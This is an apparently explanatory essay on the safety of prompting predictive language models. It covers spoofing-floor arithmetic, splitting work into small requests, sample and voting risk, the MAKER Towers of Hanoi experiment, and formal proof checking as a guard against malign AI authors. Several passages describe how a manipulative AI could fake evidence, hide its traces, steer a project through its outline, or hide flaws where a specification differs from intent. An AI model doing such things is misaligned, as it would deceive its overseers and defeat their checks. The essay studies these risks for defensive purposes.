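Instead of naming an author, a user could describe a world in which few AI systems could have written the text, or in which those that exist are safer. To make AI authorship less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing the destruction of chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare or a rise in the price of computing power, or limiting the request to the very near future. To make the AIs safer, the prompt might say that every major laboratory has switched to whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. But each added condition makes the prompt less probable. A short deadline does too, because people are less likely to solve a hard problem in one year than in twenty. Suppose the predictor gives a chip disaster a probability of one in 1,000 and a human solution to alignment within the following year a probability of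 one in 10,000. If the two are independent, the probability of both is one in 10 million. If the predictor also gives a probability of one in a million to a malign AI that would fake all the evidence, the prompt is below the spoofing floor, and the chance of a malign author is about 91%, compared with 0.1% if the prompt described only the disaster.

### Mistaken, dishonest and badly imitated humans

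Hubinger and colleagues consider text written only by humans, even very unusual ones, to be fairly safe, meaning that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It may still be incorrect. A faithful prediction of a named researcher's writing would include that person's errors and blind spots, and perhaps a habit of overselling results. Russell and colleagues found false or invented claims in five of 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had classed as human-written, compared with 41 of 100 that it had classed as AI-generated.

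An unfaithful imitation can be worse, because readers may trust it because of the name. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, one reviewer had complained that the hard part was convincing Fitbit to implement something. Gemini reused the sentence but applied it to the developers of a different product. An imitation of a scientist could similarly use her usual expressions of confidence to present a result she never checked and would reject.

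Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. If the questions make it obvious that somebody is using his answers to run a company, an accurately predicted Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation, and the researchers don't know how he would react. They suggest using premises plausible enough that the simulated person won't become suspicious, but such premises are harder to find as the requested work becomes more extraordinary.

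## Smaller requests, divided tasks and checkable outputs

A human byline has less effect the more extraordinary the requested work is. A user could instead ask only for work that a person could plausibly have done, and build large projects from many modest requests. Or the user could let the model predict an AI author and rely on a machine to check the result.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that runs from modest to extravagant, trying them in that order while measuring the quality of the output, and stopping when it no longer improves. By then the model is already doing the best work it can, so a more extravagant prompt only makes it more likely to imitate an AI author.

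Suppose a user tries four prompts to get a proof. The quality scores are invented, and the last column uses the earlier figures for a 1% prior and likelihood ratios of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| The prompt asks for a proof worthy of | Quality of the output, out of 100 | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| A good doctoral student | 52 | 1% |
| A leading specialist | 68 | 9% |
| The best research group in the field | 71 | 50% |
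| Someone far beyond any living mathematician | 71 | 91% |

The procedure rules out the fourth prompt, which adds risk but no quality. It would still allow the third, because it sets an upper limit on what to ask for without weighing quality against risk. A cautious user might prefer the second, since moving from the second to the third adds three points of quality but raises the chance of an AI author from 9% to 50%.

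The user can't tell that quality has levelled off without trying at least one prompt beyond the useful limit. A program could score the outputs on problems with known answers, so that nobody has to read them. But rising scores don't prove that the predicted author is still human. The output may have improved because the model switched from predicting a person to predicting an AI. A manipulative AI might also write work that only looks better.

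Hubinger and colleagues also limited what any method that relies on predicting people could achieve to what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, which they suggested might be five years. They hoped that the first models able to transform the world would fall below this limit, and that people could use them to help align models that exceed it.

The ceiling proposed in 2023 depends on what people could do, but a predictor estimates who probably did it, and in mathematics the two now differ. A group of specialists might be able to prove a conjecture within five years, but if AI contributed to nearly all recent proofs of that importance, the predictor will still assign a high probability to AI involvement. In such a field, a safe request has to be for something that people still commonly do without AI, which is a much lower limit.

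### A proof in ten lemmas

Suppose a mathematician has reduced an open conjecture to ten lemmas, smaller results that together imply it. She could ask the model to prove the lemmas in parallel, using a separate prompt for each, and combine the proofs herself. Or she could ask for the proofs one at a time, including all the earlier proofs in each new prompt.

In this example, which uses invented figures, each lemma independently has a one-in-ten chance of having a human proof by the date in the prompt. The predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a malign AI that would fake all the evidence. The formula for the spoofing floor then gives these results.

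| Request | Natural probability of what the prompt implies | Chance of a malign author |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lemma, in parallel | 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| Third lemma in the chain | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Fifth lemma in the chain | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Sixth lemma in the chain | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Seventh lemma in the chain | 1 in 10 million | 91% |
| Tenth lemma in the chain | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% |

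The ten parallel requests together carry a risk of about 0.01%. The last request in the chain is as dangerous as a single request for the whole proof, because both imply that all ten lemmas have proofs.

The chain looks even stranger if it is produced quickly because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The pasted proofs are also written in AI prose, which is itself evidence of an AI author. The chain can't keep getting more improbable forever, because the model should eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. But it may not infer that this author is aligned.

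The table probably overstates the danger, since lemmas are rarely independent. Mathematicians who have proved five lemmas in an outline have probably found a method that helps with the sixth, so the natural probability falls by less than a factor of ten with each lemma.

She could also leave out the proofs, state the earlier lemmas, and ask for a proof of the next one that assumes them. Mathematicians often publish results that depend on an unproved conjecture, so this prompt doesn't imply that anybody has proved the earlier lemmas. This approach rarely works in laboratory research, because the design of the next experiment depends on the results of the last one.

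Someone also has to divide alignment research into smaller tasks, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for promising ways to do it. But the model might predict a human who divides a task into pieces that are easy for people and hard for the model, which they consider a serious problem. The prompt could include an instruction to plan around an AI's strengths, but this would also indicate to the model that the person lives in a world with capable AIs.

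### A thousand samples

Small requests have to be numerous, and each one is another chance to get a malign author. If each sample has an independent probability p of a malign author, the chance of at least one in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample has a probability p of 0.1% of having a malign author, the chance that at least one of 1,000 samples does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p samples, the number at which a user should expect one to have a malign author.

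But the risks may be correlated across samples. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a malign AI having written this kind of document, and the user doesn't know which. Then either every sample has a malign author or none does, so drawing more samples doesn't add to the risk. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, with a 10% chance that the model gives a malign author a probability of 1% in every sample and a 90% chance that it gives zero.

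| Samples | Independent risk | Partly shared risk | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% | 0.1% |

james.lucassen and evhub expect a good deal of sharing, because a well-informed model should be less uncertain about the world than its users are about the model. They add that a manipulative AI could work against this by hiding its traces from the internet. The model would be less sure whether such an AI exists, so its samples would vary more, and a user who drew many of them would be more likely to get a malign one.

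When risks are small and independent, dividing a task makes it safer only if the risk per request falls by a larger factor than the number of requests rises. In the lemma example, the risk per request falls by far more than that. But if one person could easily have written a literature review, dividing it into 1,000 summaries doesn't make it safer and could increase the total risk.

### Majority votes

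A user could also put the same question to the model several times and take the most common answer. If each of three samples has an independent 1% chance of a malign author, the chance that at least two do is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The vote makes a malign answer much less likely to win, but taking three samples raises the chance that the model generates one from 1% to about 3%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think voting helps only if a malign sample can't do harm before the votes are counted. That might not be true if the predicted AI tried to attack the computers it ran on. If the three samples fully share their risk, either all of them are malign or none are, so the chance of a malign result stays at 1% and voting neither raises nor lowers it.

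Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Ten numerical answers can match exactly, but ten research plans will differ in almost every sentence. Anyone who reads all the plans to find what they have in common will also read the malign ones.

### Does divided work stay good?

Researchers studied divided work with people before language models were good enough to do it. In the late 2010s, the research organisation Ought ran experiments on what it called factored cognition, in which several people tried to solve a problem together while each saw only a small part of it for a short time. In 2021, OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise whole books by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. Only about 5% of the book summaries scored as well as an average human summary, and many read like lists of events.

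Most such schemes pass the output of one subtask to another. Hubinger and colleagues think this rules them out for predictors, because the resulting chain is too improbable. They also worry that training a model on the results would teach it that AI systems write such text.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme example of dividing a task. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

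Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned a move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

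1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Suppose each call is right 99.9% of the time, which is about the accuracy they observed. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. It is about 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. MAKER made every move correctly.

The formula assumes independent errors, but the model repeated the same mistake on some moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were more often wrong. Discarding those answers removed many of the repeated errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes when simple repetition isn't enough, and using different models.

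MAKER's calls form a chain because each starts from the disk positions that the previous call produced. But a child could have written a list of disk positions, so it would not lead a predictor to infer a remarkable author. A chain becomes dangerous when it accumulates text that few authors could have produced. A project made entirely of unremarkable steps could avoid this, even with a million of them, as long as no prompt contained the whole record.

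The experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate execution from insight. They call their results "promising" for a version in which models also divide up the task, but those results are preliminary and concern multiplying large numbers.

In a more demanding case in September 2026, Anthropic used Claude to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code (Udinmwen, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE, several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, though mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. The first attempt failed, and the second succeeded after Anthropic gave Claude a tool that made it easier to choose the next step.

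Dividing the task therefore works for some serious mathematics, though coordinating the pieces was evidently difficult. The agents already had Wiles's argument, and they could have Lean check each intermediate theorem before relying on it. A user who wants a new discovery would lack both advantages. Neither experiment tested whether many pieces of ordinary quality can add up to an idea nobody has had.

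### Work that resists division

Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems are hard to divide. Problems whose main difficulty is finding the right question are likely among them. In the lemma example, the outline may be the hardest part of the proof, and asking for it may be the kind of extraordinary request that the mathematician wanted to avoid.

Other work depends on how the parts fit together. A computer system can be vulnerable even if each part is secure by itself. A new theory has to explain many results at once, so ten people who each explain one result may produce ten incompatible theories. Much alignment research is like this, because a safety method that works by itself can fail once a capable system has a reason to get around it.

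Dividing a task can also hide the influence of a malign author. An AI that wrote only the outline could steer the whole project even if people wrote every piece, for example by leaving out the one experiment that would reveal a flaw. The outline therefore needs more scrutiny than the pieces.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit. Small steps need only small models, which are less capable of harm, and a model that sees one narrow task is easier to confine and audit. This should protect well against an AI that needs a wide view of the project to do damage, but less well against false statements within a single step.

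### Asking for too much or achieving too little

Modest requests also take longer to produce a useful result. james.lucassen and evhub compare the danger of asking a predictor for too much with the danger of finishing too late. In their toy example, people would solve alignment in 35 years on average and build dangerously capable AI in 25, with a standard deviation of five years for each. If the two dates are independent, the gap between them averages ten years with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about seven, which gives alignment an 8% chance of coming first.

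If a predictor's research saved ten years, that probability would rise to 50%. A user who cared only about success should then accept up to an 84% risk of a malign answer, since the remaining 16% chance of a benign answer, multiplied by 50%, is still 8%. Saving another ten years would raise the probability to 92%, which would justify an additional risk of up to 46%. A third decade would raise it to 99.8% and justify only about 8%. Very ambitious requests are therefore easiest to defend when failure is otherwise almost certain, and as the outlook improves, the user should ask for less and eventually stop.

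The same post asks whether a user should request two steps of a plan together or separately. Let x₁ and x₂ be the chances that the steps would succeed without any interference, and let n be the predictor's prior probability that no manipulative AI exists. One request for both steps succeeds with probability

n x₁x₂ / (n x₁x₂ + 1 − n)

and two separate requests succeed with probability

[n x₁ / (n x₁ + 1 − n)] × [n x₂ / (n x₂ + 1 − n)]

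The table shows the results when n is 99%.

| Chances of the two steps | People do both | One request for both | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 50% | 82% |

When n is close to 1, separate requests are better if x₁ and x₂ add up to less than about 1. Splitting the task therefore helps most when both steps are hard. When both are easy, the second request mainly adds another chance of getting output from a malign author. In this model, asking for both steps at once is always better than asking for one and doing the other by hand, because the person might fail at their step.

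These results depend on the strong assumptions that the steps are independent, that one malign answer ruins everything, and that the manipulative AI can match any condition the user chooses. The model also leaves out the possibility that people notice a bad answer.

### Accepting an AI author and checking the work

A user could ask for work that is safe to use whoever wrote it, instead of trying to avoid an AI author. A mathematical proof in a language such as Lean comes close to this. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense when it writes such proofs, because the proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, will reject any invalid step. The argument applies to malice as well as mistakes, since the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

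Hubinger and colleagues thought that asking for checkable outputs was unlikely to work. People knew how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. The researchers also expected any checking method to have weaknesses, especially if people read the output.

Machines can now check a much wider range of work than they could then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs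 by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such testing covers only the inputs that are tried, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Claude's no-crash proofs are fairly narrow in scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. They guarantee that for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real machine may differ from the model.

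The proofs also don't show that a library does its job. An image library could swap red and blue in every picture and the proofs would still hold. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that a checked proof applies only to its own model of a system and its own specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. Now that AI can write the proofs, they consider writing the specification the main difficulty. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

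A malign author could hide a flaw where the specification differs from what people want. If one AI wrote a program, its specification and the proof that connects them, the checker would accept a harmful program that met a badly chosen specification. An innocent version of this problem has already occurred in mathematics. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October (13%) did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

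The Riemann hypothesis proof was better protected because Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understands the proof but that he has never been more confident in one. A user who expects an AI author can likewise have people write and review the statement before the model sees it.

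This also reduces the danger of reading the output. Software can check the proof and report only whether it is valid, so people learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the AI wrote. But they lose the explanation, which mathematicians often value more than knowing that the theorem is true. If the AI writes a program instead, people have to run its code, so the specification must rule out every kind of harm that matters.

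The objection from 2023 therefore no longer holds for much of mathematics or for some properties of software, but it still holds for most alignment research. People could use formal proofs for parts of a safety plan, such as showing that the software confining an AI has no memory errors, but nobody yet knows how to write "this AI pursues the aims its developers intended" as a statement that a proof checker could verify.
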